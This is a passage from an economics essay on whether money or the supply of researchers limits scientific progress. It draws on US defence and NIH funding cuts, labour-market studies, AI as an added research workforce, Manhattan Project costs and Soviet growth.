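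If extra money speeds up research, taking it away should slow it down. Between 1945 and 1970, the Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of American university research, and the most important in engineering and the physical sciences. Political pressure then led to cuts of nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s, and the funding never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) mainly compares early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 with their peers, and technologies that depended more on the military with those that depended less.

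The universities ended up with fewer scientists, fewer new PhDs and less research. Young scientists with military funding were more likely than their peers to leave academia, and many went to industry. Some of them then became more likely to patent. But science-based innovation in the technologies concerned appears to have declined overall, and the American lead over other countries shrank. The military's science-based patents increased at first in the most exposed fields, presumably because the departing scientists took their knowledge with them, but then declined for a long time.

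The United States withdrew research money but kept its scientists, almost the reverse of what happened after 1933 in Germany, where universities lost scientists but kept their laboratories. The American scientists were as intelligent in 1975 as in 1970, and most presumably found other useful work, yet the fields they had left produced less. That supports the view that allocation limits progress in a given field. But the cut also reduced the number of PhDs, so there were soon fewer trained researchers as well as less money. Over a decade or more, the supply of researchers depends partly on earlier spending decisions.

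The main weakness is that much else changed around 1970. The Nixon administration made deep cuts to other federal science budgets, as Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) recounts, and physics went into a 15-year slump. If scientists with civilian grants were losing money too, comparing them with military-funded colleagues understates the harm from the cut. But the movement against the Vietnam War also made military research unpopular on campuses. Some scientists may have left it, or students avoided it, for reasons unrelated to money, which would make the cut look more harmful than it was.

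The decline after this 1970s cut does not necessarily contradict the weak result for defence research in the national data. The budget changes in that data mostly affected development work in companies, while the cut affected university science.

### Medical research with a smaller budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting its budget by nearly 40%. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarises a study that he and three colleagues published in *Science* that year, on what might have been lost if the NIH's past budgets had been that much smaller. NIH reviewers score every application, and the agency generally funds those with better scores first. The team used the scores to identify grants made between 1980 and 2007 that would probably not have been funded if the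 budget had been 40% smaller. They called these grants at-risk, and looked for links between them and 557 drugs that regulators approved between 2000 and 2023.

MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* and Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) give the counts, out of 557 drugs:

| Link to NIH research | Any NIH grant | At-risk grant |
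|---|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledges a grant | 40 | 14 |
| A patent cites a publication that a grant supported | 331 | 286 |
| At-risk research makes up at least 25% of a patent's citations | | 65 |

One of the 286 is Gleevec, which turned a deadly form of leukaemia into one that most patients who respond to the drug survive. But 286 is not the number of drugs that a smaller NIH would have prevented. Patents cite papers for many reasons, and the study's authors point out that a citation doesn't mean the drug depended on the work. A drug with many links to NIH research is also likely to have at least one link to an at-risk grant just by chance. If 40% of the cited NIH papers came from at-risk grants, and a drug had four such links at random, the chance of at least one would be

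1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

The actual proportion is 86% (286 of 331). The higher threshold of 25%, which 65 drugs (12%) meet, is a better guide to heavy dependence, although it is arbitrary.

This was a thought experiment with real data, because the cut never happened. If it had, some scientists who missed out on a grant would have found money elsewhere or done the work later, and other laboratories would have made some of the discoveries. The study also has gaps that make the loss look too small. It leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, as well as cases where one discovery led to a drug only through a second discovery. It also does not count the scientists who would never have trained under a smaller budget.

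The study is most useful for judging what the last dollar of funding achieves. Clancy and colleagues found no evidence that the work linked to at-risk grants was of lower quality. If reviewers could reliably pick the best projects, the bottom 40% would have contributed little to later drugs. The finding therefore supports Jones and Summers's argument that funders can't rank projects well, so a marginal project may be about as good as an average one. This support extends only to projects good enough to win funding, since even the at-risk grants had beaten many rejected applications.

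### The grants terminated in 2025

When the study appeared, a smaller cut than the one the White House proposed was already under way. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* that the NIH unexpectedly terminated 2,291 active grants in early 2025, withdrawing $2.45 billion. Assistant professors, postdoctoral researchers and students lost a disproportionate share of the grants, and so did women. Women's grants were smaller on average, but a larger share of their funding was still unspent when the NIH terminated them.

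Other totals differ, partly because they cover different periods and count different things. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, has cited cancelled NIH grants with a total value of $8.5 billion, of which $3.3 billion was unspent. *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* (Times Higher Education, 2026) cites a tracking project's count of more than 5,400 NIH grants and almost 2,000 National Science Foundation (NSF) grants that the agencies had terminated or frozen. Courts ordered the agencies to reinstate many of these grants, and about 2,600 were still frozen or cancelled by early 2026.

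Congress then rejected the larger cuts and, in January 2026, kept both agencies' budgets close to their existing levels. In November, *The Eighty-Year Bet* (Young, 2026) cited a New York Times estimate of roughly $200 billion for federal research spending, which makes the $2.45 billion a little over 1% of the total. So far, research in the United States has been severely disrupted without a large fall in its budget.

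In 2025 the NIH and the NSF made about a quarter fewer new grants than their average over the previous ten years. The NIH spent much of its delayed money late in the year, on fewer and larger awards, and its average competitive award rose from $472,000 to over $830,000. Total spending is therefore an incomplete measure of allocation, because the same budget can support many fewer projects. Science agencies also lost about a fifth of their administrative staff. By March 2026 the NIH had made about two thirds of its usual number of awards for that point in the year, and the NSF about a quarter. Arthur Daemmrich, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Times Higher Education that every administration sets new priorities and that some of the criticism was a little extreme, but he agreed that changing priorities so quickly was disruptive.

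There are early signs of an effect on the supply of researchers. In a March 2025 survey of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, a third of those who had considered an academic career likely no longer did (Harvard Gazette, *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S*, 2026). Respondents recalled their earlier plans after the upheaval had begun, which may have affected their answers, and some who say they will leave will stay. The Association of American Universities, whose members depend on federal grants, says some PhD students have had to abandon their thesis projects and some will finish more than a year late. If many young scientists do leave, the effects could last much longer than the interruption in funding, judging by the 1970s.

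Nobody can yet measure the discoveries that the terminations prevented or delayed, and Oliveira and colleagues say that their data can't show downstream effects. In the national figures, non-defence research took about 8 to 15 years to raise productivity clearly, so a loss from 2025 might not become visible until the mid-2030s. By then it may be hard to separate from other changes, such as the growing use of AI in research. The terminations also weren't random, because the administration singled out some subjects, and infectious-disease research alone lost more than 800 grants. The court rulings may eventually allow a better comparison between similar projects that did and didn't get their money back.

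## Labour-market evidence on whether money can find more researchers

A research budget is roughly the number of people employed multiplied by the cost of each. When a government raises the budget, it may get more research, or it may pay more for the same research. The outcome depends on how many more able people enter research when pay rises. If their supply is inelastic, meaning that it barely grows as pay rises, a society can give up a good deal of consumption for little extra research. This is the strongest economic objection to the idea that spending sets the pace of progress. The American wartime research office faced this problem in 1941, when its projects already occupied most of the country's top physicists.

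Suppose a country employs 1,000 researchers at $100,000 each, and salaries are the only cost of research. The government raises the budget from $100 million to $110 million. Employers compete for the people available until pay settles at about $105,800, and at that salary the money covers 1,040 researchers:

1.04 × 1.058 ≈ 1.10

The budget has grown by 10% but research by only 4%. About $5.8 million of the extra $10 million raises the pay of the original 1,000 researchers for the same work, and $4.2 million pays the 40 newcomers. The elasticity of supply, which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers divided by the percentage rise in their pay, is about 0.7. If it were zero, the whole $10 million would go to raises for the original researchers.

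The effect is just as strong for larger shifts. Moving 1% of consumption to research would raise research spending by about 20%, as an earlier example showed, but with the supply of researchers in this example, it would raise the amount of research by less than 8%.

Much of the consumption that taxpayers give up to fund researchers' pay becomes researchers' consumption, so society doesn't lose it. Only 40 people have left other work, so the country has moved far fewer real resources into research than the budget suggests. Each person who did move may still be worth a great deal.

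### The effect of federal money on pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared changes in US federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of households. Pay rose significantly when federal spending rose, most of all for physicists and aeronautical engineers. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% relative to GDP. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

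Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that in the study, which covered 1968 to 1994, pay also rose for mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay in all these fields, so the pattern is good evidence that federal money caused the increases.

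Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a 10% rise in spending buys 6.7% to 7.7% more research, so less of the increase is lost than in the example above. A correction of this size would reduce, but not eliminate, the high social returns that economists find for research.

Higher pay also affects firms that receive no federal money. A computer manufacturer has to match what defence contractors offer electrical engineers, so its own research becomes more expensive and it may do less. Some of the people the government hires therefore come from private laboratories, and the country's total research grows by less than public research does.

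This evidence describes the short run. Higher pay can't turn journalists and lawyers into electrical engineers within a year, but it can lead students to choose a different degree. Goolsbee accepted that research money could eventually attract more people to science, though he thought raising everyone's salary was a roundabout way to do it. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the number of science doctorates grew after increases in non-defence budgets, which fits a slow response.

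### Subsidising scientists instead of research

Paul Romer examined whether students do respond in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001). His growth model implies that a larger research share speeds up growth permanently, but in this paper he warned that a larger budget may not produce more research at all. Tax credits and research grants make each firm want more engineers. If the number of engineers is fixed, the firms can't all hire more, so they bid up pay instead.

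Romer argued that the need for equipment doesn't justify such subsidies, because equipment made up only 5% to 7% of research spending at American universities in the 1990s and a government could subsidise it directly at much lower cost. He also calculated that spending an extra 1% of American GDP on research, then $100 billion a year, would require about 500,000 more researchers if each cost $200,000 a year to hire and equip.

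Romer doubted that American universities would supply more researchers. Students often didn't know what scientists earned. His research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, and none sent figures on their graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools did so at the first request. Universities also had reason to keep science classes small, because they had a fixed number of history and English professors to keep busy. Science departments could limit their teaching loads by marking strictly. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Among white students, 21% started college intending to take a degree in natural science or engineering, but 13% of those who graduated had one. The number of computer science degrees was about the same in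 the 1990s as in the early 1980s, although personal computers and the internet had arrived in between.

Foreign students responded much more strongly. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning doctorates in science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. A rich country can therefore find more researchers than its own schools produce. Part of this increase moves researchers between countries without adding to the world's total, as happened when dismissed German scientists found posts abroad. However, a scientist who moves to a better laboratory may also achieve more there.

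Romer proposed that the US government spend about $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year on increasing the supply of scientists, roughly what it then spent on subsidising private demand for them. Universities would receive roughly $10,000 for each additional science or engineering graduate. Promising students would get fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, and national examinations would discourage universities from relabelling degrees or making them easier. He wanted to raise the share of 24-year-old Americans with a science or engineering degree from 5.4% to 8% within about ten years. Britain's share had already risen from 2.9% in 1975 to 8.5%, so a society can evidently change this share a great deal within a generation.

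The supply of researchers is therefore partly the result of earlier spending decisions. A government that has neglected science teaching for 20 years can't hire many scientists this year, whatever it offers to pay, and it may wrongly conclude that able people are naturally rare. But degrees alone don't produce research. In 1995, 39% of Americans who had earned life-science doctorates five or six years earlier had no permanent full-time job in science or engineering, up from 11% in 1973. Romer blamed graduate schools that trained people only for academic posts, but a shortage of posts and laboratories would produce the same figures.

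### The doubling of the medical research budget

Soon afterwards, the United States ran something close to a test in the life sciences when Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year, and then held it nearly flat. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied what happened to the people involved, to warn a government that was planning a similar increase for physics and engineering.

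The budget grew by 76% after adjustment for consumer prices, and by 66% after adjustment for the prices that biomedical laboratories pay. Research had therefore become only about 6% more expensive relative to other goods, and most of the extra money bought additional resources for research. If the supply of researchers had been nearly fixed, rising prices would have absorbed much more of the increase.

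Much of the NIH money paid for the work of postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts who have finished a doctorate but don't yet run a laboratory. Their number rose quickly, while the number of laboratory heads hardly changed. Many of the new postdocs came from other countries, and about half of the foreign-born ones had trained outside the United States. So the NIH could find trained people, but it did so mainly by recruiting them from abroad, and they mostly worked on other people's projects.

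It is hard to tell whether doubling the NIH budget sped up science. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that it did. American biomedical publications kept growing at their earlier steady rate, and biology and medicine's share of American papers did not rise with their share of the funding. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, which found that scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant published only slightly more than those who narrowly missed one. But many of the losers presumably found other funding, and a count of papers is a poor measure of their value. No one knows how many papers American laboratories would have published without the doubling.

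What happened next is clearer. By 2007 the NIH's budget had fallen 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer prices, or 10.9% after adjusting for laboratory prices, while the increased number of scientists kept applying for grants. The next table covers the NIH's main grants for individual scientists and their teams.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
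| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

By 2006 the NIH was making fewer of these awards than before the doubling began. Each award was larger on average, but the doubling had reduced young scientists' chances of starting a laboratory.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the squeeze with a model that economists use for investment in machinery. The number of researchers this year is last year's number, minus those who leave, plus those who enter. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% of them leave each year, and the government wants 1,500 within five years. The field needs 150 new researchers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 a year to maintain that number. More than half of the openings disappear just as the students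 attracted by the boom finish their training.

A slower increase would have avoided much of this. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption grows faster than the size of the change, so setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. They recommend choosing a target for research spending as a share of GDP and moving towards it gradually. They also suggest favouring younger applicants over equally good older ones, because a grant trains the scientist as well as paying for the project, and younger scientists have more years to use the training.

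The doubling is weak evidence that the supply of researchers is fixed, because postdocs came in large numbers. It is better evidence that the number of trained people can grow much faster than the number of independent posts, and that output may not keep up with either money or staff. One possible reason for the weaker growth in output is that the additional researchers were less able than those already there.

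### More researchers of lower average ability

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate how much growth in the number of American researchers has lowered their average talent. They define a researcher as a college graduate in a scientific or technical occupation who reports research or development as their main work activity. Between 1960 and 2017, the number of researchers rose sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

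Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their earnings, because nobody measured it directly in 1960. The spread of researchers' pay widened as their numbers grew, as one would expect if less able people had joined. Ekerdt and Wu also tracked individuals who changed careers, and found that those who left research had been earning less than those who stayed. If the people who leave resemble the latest recruits, those recruits are less able than the average researcher.

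Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model to these patterns in which people first decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. It implies that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49%. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, quotes a later version of their abstract that puts the fall between 37% and 53%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education to people who would not previously have gone. Researchers became a smaller proportion of graduates, which slightly raised their average ability.

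With a fall of 49%, six times as many researchers provide only about three times as much research ability:

6 × 0.51 ≈ 3.1

The figures are even less favourable for a society that wants to raise the share of its people in research. That share became about 2.3 times as large, but research ability per member of the labour force rose by only a fifth:

2.33 × 0.51 ≈ 1.19

These figures, if taken literally, imply that the people added by the larger share contributed on average about a seventh as much each as those who would have been researchers anyway (0.19 ÷ 1.33). Employers seem unlikely to have hired so many people who contributed so little. With the smaller fall of 37%, the newcomers contribute about a third as much, which is more plausible.

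The estimate also affects the debate over whether ideas are getting harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu show that Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort, spending divided by graduates' average pay, doesn't correct for a decline in researchers' ability, because average pay falls as ability does. Part of the fall in research productivity may therefore come from less able researchers rather than harder problems. The decline in ability stops once researchers' share of the labour force stops growing, whereas problems keep getting harder. In models like Charles Jones's, allowing for this decline makes the long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high.

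Pay is an uncertain measure of scientific ability, and the gap between high and low earners can widen for other reasons, such as very high salaries at a few software firms. But test scores support the same conclusion. When Denmark added PhD places after a 2002 reform, the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially, according to research by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato that Ekerdt and Wu cite. In the appendix to the journal version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu compare two groups of Americans who took the same armed-forces aptitude test about 18 years apart. Among those who went into science and engineering, the later group had lower and more widely spread scores, a change that did not occur among people in other occupations.

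Ekerdt and Wu also compared patents granted in the same year and found that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They acknowledge that inexperience could explain part of this gap. Newcomers may also need longer to reach the frontier of a field because there is more to learn, in which case equally able people would produce less early in their careers.

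### Talent that never reaches research

These estimates describe who goes into research under existing schools, pay and customs, so they don't show that a society has run out of able people. In *Who becomes an inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and traced many of them back to their childhoods. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. The gaps by race and sex were similarly large, and differences in early-childhood test scores explained relatively little of these gaps.

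Exposure to invention during childhood had a substantial effect, which depended on the field of technology and on whether the inventors around a child were men or women. Bell and colleagues think role models and personal networks are a more likely explanation than better schools or richer neighbourhoods, which would be expected to help children with many careers.

Bell and colleagues found that women and people who grew up in poorer families were as under-represented among the most influential inventors as among inventors in general. If obstacles discouraged only people who would have been mediocre inventors, those who overcame them would be unusually good, and these groups would make up a larger share of the most influential inventors than of inventors in general. The finding therefore suggests that the missing inventors include some who would have been outstanding, whom Bell and colleagues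 call "lost Einsteins". Bringing such people into research would enlarge the workforce without lowering its average ability. But patent data leave out much of science, and some of the missing inventors may be doing other valuable work.

Such obstacles have fallen in other professions. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* reports that white men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. Natural talent for these jobs is unlikely to have changed much between groups in 50 years, so many able women and black men must have been doing other work in 1960. The study attributes between 20% and 40% of growth in American market output per person over the period to the better match between people and occupations. That estimate comes from a model and covers the whole economy, but it suggests that a country can make much more use of the intelligence its people already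 have.

Talented people may also have every opportunity but choose careers that add little to progress. In *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue that the most talented people choose work that lets them apply their ability on the largest scale. If they start companies, they innovate and the economy grows. If they become rent seekers, who get rich by taking wealth from others instead of creating it, growth slows. Their choice depends on the size of markets, how contracts reward ability, and how much more each line of work pays someone who is slightly better than the next person. Murphy and colleagues argue that in most countries, rent seeking pays talented people better than starting companies.

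"The Allocation of Talent" reports that countries with a higher proportion of engineering students grew faster, and those with a higher proportion of law students grew more slowly. This is only a correlation. Fast-growing countries need engineers, so growth may explain some of the engineering enrolment, and many lawyers do work that businesses depend on. The proposed mechanism, that talented people choose the work that rewards them most, is more convincing than the correlation. It applies equally to a mathematician choosing between a university and a trading firm.

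If a country's best potential physicists become lawyers, the way it allocates people has caused a shortage of physicists. To that extent, a shortage of minds and poor allocation are compatible explanations of slow progress. This also makes Goolsbee's result less discouraging, because higher pay is one way to keep physicists out of law and banking, and better researchers could be worth something even if their number stayed the same. But pay has limits. Romer cites evidence that people with science doctorates accept substantially lower wages to keep doing science, and higher pay can't attract someone who has never considered the career.

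### Whether AI makes the supply expandable

All these ways of finding researchers are slow. A programme that introduces ten-year-olds to inventors produces few scientists in its first 15 years. In October 2026 Smith argued that AI removes this constraint. If an AI agent can work as an independent researcher, a society can have as many researchers as its chips and data centres can run. A human scientist needs decades of education and then years to reach the frontier of a field, while an AI system can take in the literature very quickly. Discoveries also make the economy richer, which pays for more chips and so more AI researchers. Smith allows that some essential task, perhaps long-range conceptual thinking, may still need people for a while, but he would bet against that lasting long.

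His argument deals well with the problem Ekerdt and Wu describe. Drawing more people into research means accepting candidates who would previously have gone elsewhere, but the thousandth copy of an AI model is as able as the first. Copies can still duplicate each other's work, perhaps more than people with different training would. Smith answers that the copies can work on different questions.

AI systems that do research depend on physical goods. Spending on them is a quantity of compute multiplied by its price, just as spending on human researchers is their number multiplied by their pay. If chip factories and power stations can't expand quickly, a larger budget raises the price of compute in the short run, as a larger defence budget once raised the pay of physicists. The supply of compute is likely to respond faster to extra spending than the supply of scientists, because a data centre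 takes much less time to build than a scientist takes to train. But someone has to decide to build it, using labour, materials and electricity that could have gone to consumers.

Laboratories may be a harder limit. Smith reports that six partnerships between Anthropic and organisations developing medicines produced about 35,000 antibody designs. The work was still largely preclinical, and people will have to make and test any designs before they can become drugs. Smith also describes how thousands of OpenAI's agents analysed a large dataset on mouse brain cells, a job that would have taken people months to a year. The data came from experiments, and the analysis produced priorities for further experiments. In both cases AI sped up the design or analysis and increased the demand for laboratory work, which needs equipment and, unless robots take over, technicians, who are also in limited supply.

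In the earlier example of a project that is 70% thinking and 30% equipment, free thinking made progress 11 times as fast once the saved salaries had gone into equipment at constant prices. If the supply of equipment is instead as inelastic as the supply of researchers was at the start of this section, each 10% of extra spending buys only 4% more equipment. The saved salaries then raise the amount of equipment by about 64%, and progress is 5.5 times as fast. Doubling the research budget after that would speed up progress by a third instead of doubling it.

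## Case histories of states that put research and industry ahead of consumer goods

A government that cannot hire enough skilled people or buy enough equipment can requisition them. It can forbid factories from making consumer goods and direct the materials and workers to projects it chooses. The United States did this for a few years during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union did it for decades, mostly in peacetime.

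### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein breaks down the total by site in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same figures. The next table groups the sites by purpose.

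| Purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | $1,005 million | 53% |
| Headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge | $156 million | 8% |
| Plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research | $97 million | 5% |
| Heavy-water plants and government overhead | $64 million | 3% |

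The plants and their utilities took about 80% of the money because a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and behaves almost exactly like the rest, so the plants had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. The largest plant, K-25, pumped uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through a little faster. Y-12 used magnets, which bend the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, and S-50 used differences in temperature. At Hanford, reactors turned some of the uranium into plutonium, which chemical works extracted.

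According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, scientists had made about four millionths of a pound of plutonium by September 1943. The contractor was to build a plant that would make about a pound a day, 250,000 times the existing stock. Physicists had first demonstrated the process only nine months earlier.

### Wartime controls on materials and labour

The project was small by wartime standards. It took less than 1% of American war spending and about 0.9% of the country's electricity, according to figures in the discussion below Wellerstein's article. But it competed with other war programmes for particular metals, machines and craftsmen, which money alone could not secure.

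Some of the metal came from consumer goods. In May 1942 the War Production Board, which controlled American industry, ordered thousands of factories to stop using iron and steel in more than 400 products within 90 days. The Office for Emergency Management's bulletin *Victory* (1942) lists bathtubs, pie plates, cash registers and fountain pens among them. Gold and silver were the only metals manufacturers could use instead. Car makers had already stopped building cars for civilians that February.

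The board also gave each war programme a priority rating, and suppliers had to schedule their orders accordingly. The Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that ran the atomic bomb project, describes in its official history how it used this system. The project's general rating was at first no higher than that of other war construction, because a higher one might have given away the secret, but from September 1942 the District could put a special AAA rating on urgent orders. It also received allotments of steel, copper and aluminium, and replaced some of the copper with silver from the Treasury's vaults, which had little other use in the war.

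The Manhattan District's volume on personnel describes similar controls on labour. The US Employment Service sent suitable applicants to the project before offering them any other job. Electricians came on loan from their employers for 90 days. The War Manpower Commission made firms release machinists and toolmakers, even when those firms were doing urgent war work and protested. The bomb project therefore drew resources away from other weapons as well as from consumer goods such as bathtubs.

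The District's history claims that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. This is believable, even though the District had reason to defend its privileges, because the project was competing with the rest of the war effort for scarce copper and toolmakers.

### Why the scientists' small share is misleading

Mukunda's column in The Korea Times cites the 4% of Manhattan Project spending that went to Los Alamos as evidence that intelligence alone is not enough. The figures support that, but they don't show that the scientists were dispensable. Including the project's other research raises the scientific share to about 9%, and that still excludes the scientists and engineers who designed the plants. The project also drew on decades of earlier physics that it didn't have to pay for.

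More importantly, an input's share of the cost doesn't measure how much the project would have lost without it. A bakery spends a small part of its budget on yeast but could not bake its usual bread without it. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." The District found many of the scientists' salary demands excessive but met them because, it said, the project could not succeed without their services. It said almost the same about its priority for materials, and both claims can be true if scientists and materials are complements.

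A better design could also yield more bombs from the plants' output. After the first test, in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium meant for one bomb into several bombs of a more efficient type developed at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he wanted no delay. If Oppenheimer was right, an idea from a laboratory with 4% of the budget could have multiplied the number of bombs the Oak Ridge plants could supply.

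Money could also partly make up for missing knowledge. In June 1942 the project's leaders told President Roosevelt that any of four methods might produce the explosive material, and the government went on to build plants for several of them. It spent another $27 million on heavy-water plants in case graphite did not work in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project used little of the heavy water. A country with less to spend would have had to choose one method, and might have chosen the wrong one.

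### The German project

Germany also had strong physicists, even after the dismissals of 1933, but it never gave them comparable resources. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the German programme had foundered by mid-1942 without getting beyond the laboratory stage, although the Americans learned this only late in the war.

Historians still disagree about why Germany did not build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Some blame scientific errors, above all by Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the project, who may have greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. Others believe that Heisenberg and some colleagues deliberately avoided pressing for a bomb. A third group stresses the German army's judgement, early in 1942, that nobody could build one in time to affect the war. Wellerstein thinks that German scientific understanding was not far behind,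 despite several errors, and that the lack of an industrial programme matters much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions.

But the errors may help explain why Germany had no industrial programme. A physicist who thinks a bomb needs tonnes of uranium-235 will tell the government that it is out of reach, and the government will keep its steel for tanks. Some of the people who might have corrected such a mistake were working for the Allies. James Franck, who left Göttingen in 1933, worked on the American project. Because Germany had lost talent and also had fewer resources, its failure doesn't show which shortage mattered more. It does show that excellent physicists could not produce a bomb without factories.

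### Soviet consumption, research and growth

The Soviet Union is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that a society's spending sets its pace of progress, because it held down consumption for half a century and progress still slowed. *Soviet Economic Growth*, Ofer's 1987 survey of Western research, reports that consumption, including education and health care, fell from 73% of national output in 1928 to 64% in 1950 and 55% in 1980. The usual share in Western countries was 65% to 71%. Between 1928 and 1940, household consumption per person declined while the volume of education and health services quadrupled, so some of what households gave up paid for training people.

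The Soviet Union spent 2% to 3% of output on research. Ofer thinks this was probably a larger share than in the United States, and that it also employed more scientists and technicians. But even if all this spending had been new since 1928, it would account for at most a sixth of the fall in consumption. Investment in factories, machines and buildings took 27% to 29% of output from about 1960, compared with about 20% in most advanced economies. Defence took 15% to 17% in the early 1980s, about three times the American share.

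Soviet output grew by an average of 4.2% a year between 1928 and 1985, a good record by international standards, but growth fell from 5.7% a year in the 1950s to 2.0% in the early 1980s. Additional labour, capital and land account for about three quarters of growth over the whole period, and for all of it after 1970, because productivity stopped rising and may have fallen. Output per person was only about half the American level at the time, so there was still plenty of existing technology to catch up with.

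These figures are Western reconstructions, and some are rough. Soviet planners set prices, so prices didn't reflect scarcity. Price indexes included new products at high initial prices, which hid inflation and made growth look faster. Managers' pay depended on the results they reported. The official growth rate for 1960 to 1980 was 6.0% a year, higher than the Western estimate of 4.2%, partly because the official measure left out most services. Western estimates for 1928 to 1937 range from 4.9% to 11.4% a year, depending on which year's prices the calculation uses.

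Ofer nevertheless considers the data basically sound, because planners could hardly have run the economy on one set of figures and published another, and researchers could check the totals against quantities of individual goods. Military secrecy makes the defence and research shares less certain. Some British economists also suspected that hidden inflation had exaggerated the growth of the capital stock. If they were right, productivity growth was somewhat higher than the figures suggest.

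### Why Soviet factories avoided new ideas

Much of the explanation may lie in what happened after the research was finished. Joseph Berliner, an American economist, compared the risks and rewards of innovation for Soviet managers with those in a market economy. He found that both were lower for Soviet managers, but the rewards were much lower.

Suppose a Soviet factory manager earns a bonus for making 1,000 tractors a month. Introducing a better engine would mean finding new suppliers and retraining workers, and the manager would lose the bonus while output temporarily fell to 700. If the new engine then allowed the factory to make 1,100 tractors a month, the planners might raise the target to 1,100. Keeping the old engine is safer for the manager. A firm with competitors would risk losing customers if it didn't improve its engine, but Soviet customers usually had no other supplier.

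The Hungarian economist János Kornai pointed out another weakness. If the state always rescues firms that lose money, their managers can survive without improving anything. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, and it appears among the standard explanations for the slowdown in seminar slides by Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*

Most research took place in separate institutes, which the state rewarded for completing projects and papers, whether or not anyone used the results. Factory managers complained that the institutes' inventions were too expensive or required materials they couldn't get. From 1973 the government tried putting researchers and factories under the same management, with mixed results at best. Managers under pressure to meet output targets often had the researchers help with production. New technology took so long to introduce that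 some was obsolete before it came into use.

Ofer adds that holding down consumption hurt productivity. When growth slowed, planners cut the growth of consumer goods first. There was less to buy with extra pay, so people had less reason to work hard. They also spent many hours looking for goods and standing in queues. People work partly to buy things like cars, clothes and holidays, so moving resources out of consumption can reduce their effort in the rest of the economy.

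Weak incentives alone don't easily explain the later slowdown, because Soviet managers had little reason to innovate in the 1950s either, when productivity was growing quickly. Weak incentives may have mattered less at first because the country could copy foreign technology. Antony Sutton, who studied hundreds of Soviet technologies from 1917 to 1965, concluded that almost all had come from abroad, though Ofer describes Sutton as perhaps the harshest Western critic. Copying became harder as technology grew more complicated, and so did planning, because the number of products and the connections between them multiplied.

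### The cost of military priority

Another explanation is that military research had priority over civilian research. It got better staff, more reliable supplies, higher rewards and more flexible organisation, and its secrecy meant that hardly any of its inventions reached civilian industry. The 2% to 3% of output that went to research therefore overstates what was available for improving tractors or refrigerators.

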